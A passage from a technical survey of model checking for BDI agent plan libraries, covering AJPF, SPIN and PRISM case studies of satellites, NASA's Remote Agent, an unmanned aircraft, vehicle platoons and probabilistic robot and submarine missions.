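| | Original plans | Corrected plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never returns in harsh weather | false | true |
| Always finishes the mission | false | false |
| Always registers a requested event | true | true |
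| Always starts work on a registered event | true | true |
| States | 167 | 282 |
| Transitions | 242 | 373 |
| Time to build the graph | 54 s | 129 s |

The drone may never finish because no object ever appears, or because a storm begins every time it is about to patrol or return. Neither loop is clearly a fault in the plans, since, for example, no plan could find an object that never appears.

A search that varied only the starting beliefs couldn't produce the interrupted parking. If the drone detected an object at the start, it would never begin to patrol, and if it didn't, it would never detect one later.

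Archibald and colleagues' analysis covers only the environments that δ allows, although they describe it as covering all possible ones. Both plans for `pause` require harsh weather, so neither would apply if the storm passed just before the drone chose one. This never happens in the model, because its storms last until the drone has waited. An engineer could expose the gap by letting storms also end on their own. The gap would probably do no harm here, because under CAN's rules the drone would retry `patrol_task` and go back to patrolling. A more serious omission is a storm that catches the drone halfway home, which can't happen in the model because `return` takes a single step.

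### Trying every combination of readings

In *Practical Verification*, Dennis and colleagues list the inputs an agent can receive and let the search try every combination, instead of predicting how the world changes.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) describe their tool, AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), in *Model checking agent programming languages*. The agent's Gwendolen code runs in an interpreter written in Java and built with the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), a toolkit for several BDI languages. The interpreter runs inside Java PathFinder, a virtual machine that can return to an earlier point in a run and take a different branch. AJPF uses the same procedure to test guards and to test the beliefs mentioned in a property, so a belief means the same thing in both.

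To check an agent, the engineer first reads the code that turns raw sensor data into beliefs. In the satellite described below, for example, when a thruster's fuel pressure falls below a threshold, this code adds the belief that the thruster is broken. The engineer lists every belief the code can add or remove, then replaces the sensors with a small Java program. Each time the agent acts, this program picks a random set of beliefs from the list. Java PathFinder branches the search at each random choice and explores every possible set.

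Dennis and colleagues treat reasoning as instantaneous, so readings change only when the agent acts. Their search can't find a failure in which a reading changes after the agent tests a guard but before it performs the plan's first action. Archibald and colleagues' model can expose such a failure because its environment may change before every reasoning step. In that respect, arbitrary readings cover less than a well-chosen transition function.

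### What a successful check proves

In one example, a robot searches a 3 × 3 grid for a person buried in rubble. At each action, the robot either sees a person or doesn't. AJPF showed that the robot believes it can leave only if it believes that it has found the person or that the area is empty, and that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited all nine squares.

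Neither result establishes that the robot will find anyone. Dennis and colleagues used an automatic logic prover to show that the robot eventually finds the person, combining the second result with three assumptions about the world: the sensor detects a person exactly when the robot is in the same square, the robot is always where it believes it is, and the person stays in one square. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the person could move into a square that the robot has already searched.

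They divided the work the same way for a car's cruise control. Other researchers had already proved that cars avoid collisions if they follow a formula for safe distance. AJPF showed that the agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. If a faulty sensor wrongly reports a safe distance, the agent can satisfy this property and still hit the car in front. The check rules out bad decisions given the agent's beliefs, but separate evidence has to show that those beliefs are accurate.

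The cruise control also has a deliberate gap. Its only plan for responding when the driver presses the accelerator requires a safe distance and no pressure on the brake. If either condition is false, no plan applies and the car doesn't speed up.

AJPF can also check for coverage more directly. An AJPF property can refer to what an agent intends, and an agent intends a goal only if it has selected a plan for it. For a second robot, which lifts rubble, Dennis and colleagues proved that whenever it believes there is a person at some position, it eventually either intends to free that person or believes the person is free. This would fail if the robot never found an applicable plan. An engineer could write a similar property for any goal g:

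□ (G g → ◇ (I g ∨ B g))

Here □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". G means that the agent has the goal, I that it intends the goal, and B that it believes the goal is achieved. The property allows a temporary gap, because the agent only has to find a plan eventually. It also doesn't guarantee that the chosen plan works, so the engineer would need to write a property for each subgoal too.

### What arbitrary readings cost

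With n independent true-or-false readings, the search has to try 2ⁿ combinations each time the agent acts, which is over a million for twenty readings. Merging identical states stops the number of states from growing with the length of the run, but each state where the agent acts can still have 2ⁿ outgoing transitions. These states can also differ in their readings in 2ⁿ ways, so the total number of transitions can grow as 4ⁿ.

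Dennis and colleagues report state counts and times for a group of satellites flying in formation. Each satellite has three thrusters, each with a spare fuel line. The number of combinations in the table depends on which inputs they allowed to vary.

| Check | Inputs that vary | Combinations per action | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no thruster failures | 2 | 4 | 33 | 10 s |
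| One satellite, one thruster can fail | 4 | 16 | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| One satellite, all three can fail | 8 | 256 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Leader of four satellites, one formation | 4 | 16 | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Leader of four satellites, changing formation | 4 | 16 | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The state counts also depend on the property, because AJPF tracks how much of the property each run has satisfied. The checking time depends on how much reasoning the agent does between states, so the leader's checks take longer than one would expect from their state counts.

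Even the largest single-satellite check covers only one target position, while the two formations have seven between them. Covering all seven would mean repeating the two position-related inputs for each position, which would add twelve inputs and raise the number of combinations from 256 to over a million.

Some simplifications lose nothing. For example, one satellite input contains the name of a route computed elsewhere, and the agent passes this name on without examining it, so Dennis and colleagues could replace all possible names with one. They also checked each satellite separately, treating messages from the others as further inputs, and used logic to combine the results. This approach covers the messages they listed, but not corrupted messages or a malicious satellite.

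### Gaps in the satellite's plans

Dennis and colleagues had already tested the satellite agent in simulation and on physical hardware before they ran AJPF. The checks still led them to add plans for cases in which information changes quickly. The final code has four plans for the event that a thruster breaks:

```
broken : aborted                              <- forget "fixed"
broken : repairable & not aborted & not fixed <- switch fuel line
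broken : not repairable & not aborted         <- abort
broken : repairable & fixed & not aborted     <- forget "fixed"; abort
```

A thruster counts as repairable while it uses its first fuel line, and as fixed once it stops reporting a fault. Among the cases they added, Dennis and colleagues describe one where a thruster breaks after the satellite has aborted and one where a repaired thruster reports a fault again. These match the first and last plans.

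The other two plans cover only three of the eight combinations of `aborted`, `repairable` and `fixed`. The added plans cover the remaining five, and the four guards never overlap. A solver would have found these gaps from the guards alone, but it wouldn't have shown how the agent could reach them. For instance, the last plan applies only when a thruster has recovered while still on its first fuel line, which could happen if the pressure reading flickers.

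### Ruling out impossible readings

Some combinations of readings seem physically impossible. Consider a drone with two plans for a low battery:

```
low_battery : airborne & not landed  <- fly_home
low_battery : landed & not airborne  <- stop_motors
```

If the "landed" and "airborne" readings can take any values, the search reports one gap when both are true and another when both are false. An engineer who considers the first report a false alarm can add the constraint "never both landed and airborne". The search then skips that combination and reports only the gap where both are false.

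The stricter constraint that exactly one of the readings must be true removes both reports, but it can hide a real gap. Suppose `landed` comes from a switch in the drone's legs, and `airborne` from an altimeter that responds only above one metre. Half a metre off the ground, neither reading is true, so the drone has no plan for a low battery during take-off. Even the weaker constraint that the readings are never both true would hide a gap if the leg switch could stick.

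Dennis and colleagues' cruise-control check included a driver who brakes and accelerates at the same time. They note that this may seem unrealistic, but a faulty sensor could send contradictory information. Only the braking plan applies in that case, so including this combination caused no false alarm.

Constraints are tempting because they also shrink the search. For five pairs of opposite readings, the number of combinations per action falls from 1,024 to 243 if at most one reading in each pair can be true, and to 32 if exactly one must be true.

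A constraint on how the world changes over time can also hide a failure. In Bordini, Fisher and colleagues' *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, a robot collects rubbish and takes it to an incinerator. Its arm may fail to pick up a piece, but never more than twice. The robot has two plans for picking up rubbish:

```
ensure_pick : garbage_here  <- pick; ensure_pick
ensure_pick : true          <- (do nothing)
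```

If the arm broke permanently, the robot would keep using the first plan forever. The search can't find this endless loop because the third attempt always succeeds in the model.

Engineers can instead put an assumption in the property, in the form "if the assumption holds, the agent succeeds". Dennis and colleagues did this for the satellite, assuming for example that every planned route takes it to the right position. Readers can then see what the result depends on without inspecting the code that simulates the environment.

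However, this makes the property more complex, so it takes more computation to check. Assumptions about all three thrusters made the satellite's property too large to process in a reasonable time, so Dennis and colleagues allowed only one thruster to fail. The check also assumed that a broken thruster never leads the satellite to abort. Aborting is the agent's own decision, so a faulty plan that aborted unnecessarily would still pass.

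No search can warn that its own assumptions are wrong, although a separate program can monitor them while the agent operates.

### Checking code or checking the language

Gwendolen takes the first applicable plan and CAN allows any applicable plan, so AJPF and the CAN tools can reach different conclusions about the same plan library. The plans for Bordini and colleagues' rubbish robot also rely on the robot taking the first applicable one. While it sees rubbish, it uses the plan that picks the rubbish up. Under CAN's selection rule, it could choose the empty plan immediately and go to the incinerator with nothing to drop.

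The programmer could make the order irrelevant by changing the second guard to `not garbage_here`. Making guards exclusive isn't always wise, though, because it removes the overlap that failure recovery depends on.

If the two checks differ only in how they select plans, CAN's executions include every execution of an agent that always takes the first applicable plan. So if every CAN execution succeeds, every execution of that agent does too. If only some CAN executions succeed, the agent may still fail. Suppose the first plan retries an impossible goal forever and the second would work. CAN has a successful execution that starts with the second plan, but the agent never gets to that plan.

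Checking code avoids a mismatch between model and program only if the engineers deploy the interpreter that AJPF checked. In *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster note that a language's standard interpreter is often faster and more up to date than the AIL version. The two should behave alike because they follow the same language definition, but AJPF checks only the AIL version.

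Running real code can make model checking much slower, as a project that preceded AJPF shows. Bordini and colleagues translated AgentSpeak programs into the input language of SPIN, an established model checker, and separately into Java for Java PathFinder. For one property of the rubbish robots, SPIN explored 333,413 states in 66 seconds, while Java PathFinder took almost 19 hours to explore 236,946.

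The SPIN translation needs fixed limits on the number of beliefs, events and intentions. If a run exceeds the limit on intentions, for example, the check stops with an error, so a limit that is too low doesn't hide the run. A coverage gap can still go unnoticed, because the translated agent discards any event that has no applicable plan. To find the gap, the engineer has to check a property that fails when the event is discarded.

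Dennis, Fisher and Webster combine the two approaches. AJPF runs the code once and records the graph of states, labelling each state with the facts that the properties mention. It then exports the graph to another model checker. They tested this on a satellite leader, using six increasingly complex properties:

| Property | AJPF alone | AJPF builds the graph | SPIN checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min 25 s | 5 min 17 s | 2 s |
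| 2 | 5 min 54 s | 5 min 50 s | 3 s |
| 3 | 7 min 9 s | 6 min 28 s | 4 s |
| 4 | 8 min 50 s | 7 min 34 s | 6 s |
| 5 | 9 min 22 s | 8 min 27 s | 10 s |
| 6 | ran out of memory for the property | 8 min 51 s | 22 s |

Exporting the graph saves little time for a single property, because running the code takes most of the time, but the same graph can be reused to check other properties. Building the largest graph once and checking all six properties would take roughly ten minutes, whereas AJPF alone needs almost 37 minutes for the first five. However, AJPF can no longer stop early when it has explored enough to settle one property. Certification may also become more expensive, because the authorities would have to approve a second tool.

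Dennis and colleagues also exported graphs to PRISM, which can account for how often a reading is wrong. In their example, an unmanned aircraft has a radar that detects a possible collision 90% of the time. PRISM calculated a 90% probability that the aircraft evades when a collision is possible, so in this model the agent's plans add no failures beyond those of the radar. A search that allowed the radar to miss, without accounting for how often, would show only that the aircraft may fail to evade, which is true of any aircraft with an imperfect radar.

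## What verification found in spacecraft, aircraft and vehicle controllers

Researchers have exhaustively checked several controllers that fly or drive, or that control realistic simulations. The checks exposed real faults, but few of these were coverage gaps. Of the four controllers in the table, only the satellite agent had missing plans.

| Controller | Model checker | Size of the search | Fault |
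|---|---|---|---|
| Formation-flying satellite | AJPF | Up to 16,609 states, 1 h 19 min | Missing plans |
| Remote Agent, a spacecraft controller | SPIN | 3,000 to 200,000 states, at most 20 s | Four timing faults and one inefficiency |
| Unmanned aircraft | AJPF | 365 states, 1 h 59 min | A plan that failed to delete an old belief |
| Vehicle in a platoon | AJPF | About 12 hours | None reported |

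The state counts aren't comparable across tools because SPIN searched a small hand-written model, while AJPF ran the agents' actual code. AJPF took about 20 seconds for each new state of the aircraft agent.

### Missing plans in a tested satellite

AJPF exposed gaps in the satellite agent of Dennis and colleagues, such as the case where a thruster breaks after an abort, that deliberate attempts to make the system fail had missed. In simulation, a program called a "gremlin" inserted hardware failures at specified points. On the physical test rig, the researchers pushed satellites off course by hand.

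A gremlin can expose that gap only if someone thinks to break a thruster at that point, whereas AJPF reached it without that prompt. The readings were arbitrary, so the result doesn't show how often a thruster in orbit would behave this way.

The satellite is also a more convincing example than a program written to demonstrate a model checker, because its developers did not originally write the code to be verified.

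### Timing faults in the Remote Agent

The Remote Agent controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft during an experiment in May 1999. An onboard planner composed its mission plans, so the agent didn't rely on a plan library the way a BDI agent does. Another component, the Executive, carried out the plans by running several tasks at once. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues checked part of the Executive in 1997, as they describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

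A task may need a condition to hold while it runs, such as a camera being on. The task locks that condition in a table, which stops other tasks from turning the camera off. A background program called the daemon wakes whenever the table or the spacecraft's state changes. If a locked condition no longer holds, the tasks that depend on it have to stop.

The researchers reduced about 3,000 lines of LISP code to a 500-line model for SPIN. They kept the operations on the lock table, left out most other details and included only a few tasks and conditions. Building the model took about twelve person-weeks, and checking it took a week. They did not prove that their simplifications preserved every error, so some may have been missing from the model. Every error they found in the model was also in the LISP code.

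They checked two properties:

- every task releases its locks before it ends;
- whenever a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it stops.

SPIN found one violation of the first property and three of the second. The fifth error only made the program do some work twice. In the violation of the first property, the daemon could interrupt a task while the task was releasing a lock, so the task ended with the lock still in place. The programmers had protected the rest of the task against interruptions, but not the release.

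One of the other violations involved the daemon's method of keeping track of events. Each event increased a counter, so that the daemon could notice changes that happened while it was busy. The failure took four steps:

1. The daemon finishes a check and sees that the counter hasn't changed.
2. It decides to sleep until the next event.
3. A locked condition fails, which increases the counter.
4. The daemon goes to sleep without looking at the counter again, so it misses the failure.

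This is a race, a fault that appears only when concurrent steps happen in a particular order. Adding a plan or changing a guard wouldn't remove it. The researchers suggested making the test and the decision to sleep a single step that no other task could interrupt.

A BDI agent can have a similar fault between testing a guard and acting, which the satellite checks could not reveal for sensor readings.

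### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999 and achieved 70% of its objectives. The next morning, the Executive stopped because two of its tasks were each waiting for an event that only the other could produce. This deadlock came from the same kind of race that SPIN had found in the daemon, but in another part of the code.

Nobody had checked the code that deadlocked, because programmers wrote it after the 1997 study ended. Model checking therefore did not miss the fault. The developers had acknowledged the earlier errors, but the same pattern appeared again in the new code.

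Havelund and colleagues then tried to find the cause over a weekend without talking to the flight team. One group read the source code and extracted about 700 lines that looked suspicious. A second group built a small model in Java without knowing where the first group suspected the fault was. They checked the model with an early version of Java PathFinder, which translated Java programs into SPIN's input language, and found the deadlock.

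The researchers began the search knowing that the failure involved communication between the planner and the Executive, and members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997. The experiment shows that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion about a short piece of code, but it is weaker evidence that the same team would have found the race in the whole Executive before launch.

More than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground had not produced the deadlock. The flight team prepared a correction but didn't send it to the spacecraft, because they had not tested it enough and thought the deadlock very unlikely to recur. The Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives that Friday.

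### An old fuel reading in an unmanned aircraft

The fault in the unmanned aircraft's agent was in the body of a plan. Webster, Cameron and colleagues checked a Gwendolen agent that flies a simulated aircraft from one airport ramp to another (*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*). The agent polls seven subsystems, including air traffic control, the fuel system and a route planner.

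Webster and colleagues wrote 23 properties based on the Rules of the Air and on interviews with experts about what a competent pilot does. One property requires that whenever the agent believes another aircraft is on a collision course, it eventually believes it has entered its emergency-avoidance phase. This would fail if the agent had no applicable plan for the other aircraft. The property doesn't cover the manoeuvre itself. The researchers assume the sensors are accurate, the route planner produces a turn to the right and the flight controls follow it.

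Another property requires the agent to eventually delete every fuel reading, and AJPF found that this property was false. The agent requests its fuel level three times during a mission, but its plans deleted only two of the readings. The one from before the first taxi stayed in the belief base.

An extra reading is dangerous because the agent gives the route planner whatever fuel level its guard matches. Suppose the aircraft has 40 litres left but still holds an old reading of 200. A guard that tests for "some fuel level F" can match either reading, so the agent could accept a route that needs more fuel than it has. The agent has an applicable plan, so the coverage figure for its guards would not reveal the problem.

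The correction added one step to a plan. In much simplified form, the new version is:

```
poll : taxi_route_ready & fuel(F)  <- request_flight_route(F); forget fuel(F)
```

AJPF found the violation in less than six minutes, after exploring 28 states, because one counterexample was enough. Confirming the correction took almost two hours because the search had to cover every execution.

Simulated flights had not revealed the fault, because the aircraft always carried enough fuel for the test. However, finding it may not have required an exhaustive search. The agent takes a fuel reading before taxiing on every mission, so the old reading should have remained among its beliefs in ordinary runs too. A test that checked those beliefs after landing would probably have found the fault, so the decisive step was specifying that old readings must be removed.

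### Using a flight simulator to correct the model

One of the Rules of the Air forbids an aircraft from flying within 500 feet of another. The agent's ordinary readings include only an alert about nearby aircraft, so a search over those readings can show that the agent reacts to the alert, but not how far apart the aircraft stay.

Webster and colleagues therefore built a second model of the environment with positions, speeds and headings. It covers one scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on at the same height and never turns. They also reduced the agent to the plans it needs to avoid the other aircraft. AJPF tested detection ranges from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps and verified that the aircraft stay at least 500 feet apart at each one.

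They then compared the model with a detailed flight simulator at the longest detection range.

| | Closest distance between the aircraft |
|---|---|
| First model, with instant turns | 1,129 feet |
| Revised model, turning at 0.83° per second | 929 feet |
| Flight simulator | 820 feet |

The difference led them to the unrealistic turns, which they corrected before repeating the check. The revised model still keeps the aircraft 109 feet further apart than the simulator. Overestimating the separation could hide a violation if the safety margin were small, but the margin in the simulator is 320 feet. However, the comparison doesn't cover the shorter detection ranges.

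Adding physical detail can also make a search less thorough. Webster and colleagues note that if no aircraft in the model approaches head-on, the sensor never sends an alert, and the search never reaches the avoidance plans. They recommend several models with different amounts of detail. With a simple model that switches the alert on and off, the search can explore all the agent's reactions. A physical model can then be used to check the distances.

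### Plans left out of a vehicle platoon

A check can also influence which plans programmers include. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) studied an agent for vehicles that follow a human-driven leader in a closely spaced line. To join the middle of the line, a vehicle asks the leader for permission. Before granting it, the leader has another vehicle open a gap of about 17 metres. The joining vehicle's driver then changes lane by hand. Next, the agent switches on automatic speed control and, once the vehicle is close enough to the one in front, automatic steering.

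The researchers divided the verification between two tools because AJPF was too slow for the whole platoon and could not check timing. AJPF checked an individual agent's decisions against all combinations of the listed messages and readings. Uppaal, a model checker for timed systems, checked a hand-built model of a leader and three other vehicles. It verified, for example, that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds under the assumed durations of each manoeuvre. Those checks took less than three seconds.

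Kamali and colleagues report no violations. Many of their AJPF properties forbid an action under certain conditions, such as changing lane without the leader's agreement. Checking such a property can't reveal a missing plan, because an agent that does nothing also satisfies it. They also verified that the vehicle eventually starts to change lane once it has permission, a property that an agent without a lane-change plan would violate.

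The table in the study's published extract covers a vehicle that has changed lane and is close enough to the one in front. Comparing the guards in the extract shows that one combination has no plan. This comparison is not part of the study.

| Automatic speed control | Automatic steering | What the published plan does |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | Switches on both |
| on | off | Switches on the steering |
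| on | on | Tells the leader that it has joined |
| off | on | No plan in the extract |

The last case should be rare, because the plans switch on speed control before steering, but it could arise if speed control failed after steering came on. The extract contains only some of the agent's plans, so another part of the program may handle this case.

The researchers knowingly left a larger gap in the verified agent. It lacks two procedures that a platoon needs, one for staying safe during a temporary communication delay and one for breaking up if the delay is too severe to recover from. Including them made the search so large that AJPF could no longer verify any property. The same verified code controls the researchers' simulated and experimental vehicles, so the guarantee applies to a real program, but one without plans for a foreseeable emergency.

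*Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) extends this approach to the space around each vehicle. A vehicle first claims space in the next lane, then turns the claim into a reservation if it decides that changing lanes is safe.

### Asking an agent what stops it

Model checkers report faults to engineers, but inspectors and operators may also want to know why an agent won't act. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design for answering that question, in which a BDI agent makes the robot's main decisions and a separate program, the Explainer, stores the agent's readings, beliefs and choices of plan.

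One example is a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store. An inspector asks why it can't go to a certain waypoint. The Explainer has the agent evaluate the instruction to go there without carrying it out, then reports what prevents the plan from running, perhaps that the waypoint is too close to a storage drum.

This could help an inspector distinguish deliberate refusals from oversights, which is not possible from the guards alone. If a safety distance blocks the plan, the refusal is intentional, but if the plan is blocked because the program never sets a required belief, the inspector has probably found a coverage gap. Each question covers only one instruction in one situation, so the method would find gaps only where someone thought to ask. Luckcuck and colleagues also recommend exhaustive checks of the agent. They had not yet implemented the design, so it provides no evidence about how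 many faults such questions would uncover.

### How far the results apply to other agents

None of these studies made a controlled comparison by applying verification and testing to the same version of a program, with similar effort, and comparing the faults each found. For the Remote Agent, 18 months of testing on simpler testbeds found 100 to 200 bugs, which were then fixed. About seven weeks' work with SPIN exposed five errors in a small part of the system. The developers believed that they would not have found those errors through testing, but this was an informed judgement rather than a measured result.

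The order of the work in the satellite and aircraft studies also favours model checking. Both teams tested their agents first, so the model checker could find only faults that testing had missed. Neither team ran the model checker on an untested copy and then counted how many more faults testing found.

The studies can't provide a defect rate for plan libraries either. Developers of the tools took part in all four, and the researchers chose which systems and properties to check. A study that finds an interesting fault may also be more likely to be published. Finding missing plans in one of three BDI agents therefore doesn't imply that a third of all agents lack plans, and the platoon result doesn't establish that the platoon's library is complete.

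To estimate a rate, researchers would need a sample of libraries selected without regard to known faults. They would have to check the same kind of property in each library, such as whether every goal the agent adopts eventually has an applicable plan, and report passes as well as failures.

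## Diagnosing a failing execution and repairing the library

A counterexample shows one way an agent can fail, but an engineer needs the rest of the graph to decide what to change. For example, when the conference agent has no car and no budget, it may need another plan, or it may only need to file its expense claim first.

The diagnosis depends on which other executions succeed, and on whether the agent or its environment makes the choices that lead to them.

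| What the search finds | Likely fault | Repair to consider |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can always reach the goal if it chooses well | A poor order or selection | Change the order of tasks or the rule for choosing plans |
| No execution reaches the goal | A missing plan, a guard that is too narrow, or a goal that is out of reach | Add a plan or widen a guard; if the goal is out of reach, give the agent a different one |
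| Some executions reach the goal, but the environment can prevent it | A move by the environment that the plans don't answer | Add a plan for each such move, or justify ruling the move out |

A formula stating that some execution succeeds can't separate a poor choice by the agent from an unhelpful environment, because the operators A and E treat both as arrows of the same kind. The engineer can separate them by working backwards from the goal:

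```
mark every state in which the goal holds
repeat until nothing changes:
    where the agent moves next, mark the state
        if at least one arrow leads to a marked state
    where the environment moves next, mark the state
        if it has arrows and all of them lead to marked states
```

If this procedure marks the starting state, the agent can reach the goal whatever the environment does. If the starting state stays unmarked but some path leads to the goal, success depends on the environment.

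If no path leads to the goal, the engineer still has to find out whether a new plan could help. One way is to search again without the plan library, letting the agent perform any action whose precondition holds. If this search reaches the goal, the agent has the actions it needs, but the plans in the library don't combine them correctly. If it doesn't, no new plan built from the same actions will work.

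### Adding probabilities

A search that lets the environment do anything will often find that the environment can prevent success. For instance, a drone can always meet another storm. An engineer can use probabilities to judge which of these failures are worth repairing.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a graph in which the agent chooses an action in each state and the result of that action is random. If the agent takes action a in state s, it reaches state t with probability δ(s, a)(t). A strategy specifies which action to take in each state. Once the engineer fixes the agent's strategy, it no longer has choices to make, so it has a single probability of reaching the goal. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM calculates the highest and lowest such probabilities over all strategies.

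For the highest, let V(s) be 1 in every state where the goal holds. In any other state,

V(s) = the maximum, over the available actions a, of Σₜ δ(s, a)(t) · V(t)

The checker can start with 0 for all the other states and apply this equation repeatedly, which brings the values ever closer to the answer. Taking the minimum instead gives the lowest probability.

| Lowest | Highest | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
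| 1 | 1 | The agent succeeds however it chooses |
| below 1 | 1 | Good choices are enough |
| below the highest | between 0 and 1 | Good choices help, but some failures are due to chance |
| 0 | 0 | No strategy succeeds |

If the two values are equal and lie between 0 and 1, the agent's choices make no difference. A probability of 1 is slightly weaker than a guarantee that every path succeeds. A robot that keeps retrying a grip with a 90% chance of success per attempt will eventually succeed with probability 1, but the graph still contains an endless execution in which every attempt fails.

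### A robot that packs two products

Archibald, Calder and colleagues at Glasgow, who developed the bigraph model, first added probabilities to CAN in *Probabilistic BDI Agents* (2021). They gave each action several possible outcomes and fixed in advance how the agent chooses its plans and intentions, so each model produced one probability. They extended the work in 2023.

The example is a robot that has to wrap two products and store them before they spoil. Each product has two plans. One uses a cheap bag, needs at least three steps before the deadline, and has a 10% chance of ruining the product. The other uses an expensive bag, can be used right up to the deadline, and always works. In the 2023 version, product 1 spoils after 10 steps and product 2 after 14.

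Archibald, Calder and colleagues, in *Quantitative Modelling and Analysis of BDI Agents*, compared six rules for deciding which product to work on next. These are the results when the robot adopts both tasks at the start and always uses its preferred applicable plan:

| Rule for the next step | Both packed | Only product 1 | Only product 2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most urgent product first | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
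| First to arrive (product 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Alternate between products | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Random, weighted by urgency | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| As above, but unwrapped products take priority | 0.51 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| As above, also counting the steps still needed | 0.97 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |

The plans and guards are the same in every row, so the fault is in the order of work. Changing how the robot selects plans raises the best result only from 0.97 to 0.98. An engineer who saw a product spoil because no plan applied might have added an emergency plan, when the robot only needed to start on that product sooner.

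How much a fault matters can also depend on the order in which the agent works on its tasks. Archibald and colleagues raised the cheap plan's failure rate from 10% to 90%. When the robot worked on the most urgent product first, the probability that it saved product 1 fell from over 0.9 to below 0.4. Under the best rule, the probability of packing both products fell by no more than 0.2. The robot switches between products under that rule, so it more often reaches the wrapping stage with too little time for a cheap bag and uses an expensive one.

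### Letting the model checker find the strategy

Trying six rules can't show that no other rule is better. Archibald and colleagues, in their work on strategy synthesis, also from 2023, left the choices open and used PRISM to find the best strategy. They also made the actions less reliable, so that wrapping and moving each fail 30% of the time with a cheap bag and 10% with an expensive one.

| Outcome for both products | Probability |
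|---|---|
| Packed, under the worst strategy | 0 |
| Packed, under the best strategy | 0.6561 |
| Packed with at least one cheap bag, under the best strategy | 0.3969 |
| Packed with two cheap bags, under the best strategy | 0 |

The best strategy wraps the more urgent product, then the other, and moves them only when both are wrapped. Its success rate is 0.9⁴, the probability that four actions with expensive bags all work. The deadlines therefore don't lower its success rate, and only more reliable actions or a way to recover from a failed one could raise it. With one cheap bag, the success rate is 0.7² × 0.9², or 0.3969. Without deadlines, two cheap bags would succeed with probability 0.7⁴, about 0.24, so the deadlines cause the 0 in the last row.

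The published program appears to contain a misprint that would create a coverage gap. Its guard for wrapping product 2 in an expensive bag tests whether product 1 has at least three steps left. The best strategy can use a cheap bag for product 1 but not for both products, so it must reach product 2 when product 2 has fewer than three steps left. Product 1's deadline is four steps earlier, so the printed guard would also be false, leaving no applicable plan for product 2. The reported results therefore suggest that the model tested product 2's own deadline, as the earlier versions do.

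### Ranking the faults of a submarine

Archibald and colleagues (2025) extended the method to uncertain beliefs, using the example of a submarine that must find a pipeline, survey it and report back. Each belief has two counts, one of the evidence for it and one of the evidence against it. The agent holds the belief if the first count is larger, its negation if the second is larger, and neither if they are equal. A tie can therefore leave an event uncovered even when its plans have the guards `b` and `not b`.

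The submarine has three plans for each stage of the mission, one for each operating depth. PRISM found that the best strategy is to scan at high depth, then survey and report at low depth. Each of these actions works 90% of the time.

| Stage | If the action goes wrong | Share of missions lost here |
|---|---|---|
| Scan for the pipe | The agent doesn't believe it has found the pipe, so no survey plan applies | 10% |
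| Survey it | The thruster fails, so no reporting plan applies | 9% |
| Send the report | The report is lost, but the agent has completed its plan | 8.1% |

The highest probability of completing the mission is 0.81, but the probability that the submarine also believes it has sent the report is only 0.73. The shares in the table, which follow from the published action probabilities, show that more than two-thirds of the losses are coverage gaps, even though every stage has three plans. All the plans for a stage have the same guard, so when one doesn't apply, none of them do.

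The lowest probability is 0. In Archibald and colleagues' figures, the submarine starts with three units of evidence that it has not found the pipe, and a successful scan at low depth adds three units that it has. The evidence is then tied, so no survey plan applies even when the scan detects the pipe. This problem seems more basic than the one they suggest, which is that the submarine may have scanned at too low a depth and missed the pipe.

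The researchers did not evaluate any repairs, but their figures are enough to calculate the effect of several. The goal here is for the submarine to find the pipe and believe it has sent the report.

| Repair | Highest probability of reaching the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| Scan again if the first scan finds nothing | 0.80 |
| Let the submarine report with a broken thruster | 0.81 |
| Both of these | 0.89 |
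| Send the report once more if it was lost | 0.73 |

Letting the submarine report with a broken thruster requires removing `thruster_functional` from the guards of the reporting plans. The model allows this because reporting requires no active movement, but the repair makes sense only if an interrupted survey is worth sending. Resending a lost report does not change the submarine's belief that the report is unsent, because of how the model counts evidence. The submarine starts with two units of evidence that it has not sent the report, and the loss adds two more. A successful second attempt adds only three units of evidence that it has, which do not outweigh those four, even though the operators now have the report.

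The programmer could add the second scan with a new subgoal between finding and surveying the pipe:

```
confirm_pipe : pipe_found      <- (do nothing)
confirm_pipe : not pipe_found  <- scan_high
```

This raises the highest probability of completing the mission, but the lowest stays at 0 because the repair has its own coverage gap. After a successful scan at low depth, the evidence is tied, so neither guard holds. Replacing both plans with `confirm_pipe : true <- scan_high` removes the gap. The submarine then always scans twice, and the lowest probability rises to 0.54, the same as for an agent that makes the worst choice of depth at each stage.

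### Changing the order of tasks

A rover in the strategy-synthesis paper runs out of plans although its guards cover every position it can be in. It has to visit two sites, run an experiment at each and return to base. For the experiment at site 2, the plans are, in simplified form:

```
experiment_2 : at_base   <- move_to_site_2; perform_2
experiment_2 : at_site1  <- move_to_site_2; perform_2
experiment_2 : at_site2  <- perform_2
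```

Site 1 has three matching plans. Storm, a second probabilistic model checker, found that the highest probability of completing both visits is 1 and the lowest is 0. One failing execution goes like this, assuming that each experiment requires the rover to be at its site:

1. The rover drives from base to site 1 for the first task.
2. Before running the experiment, it turns to the second task and drives to site 2, using the `at_site1` plan.
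3. It returns to the first task, can't run the experiment from site 2, and uses another plan to drive back to site 1.
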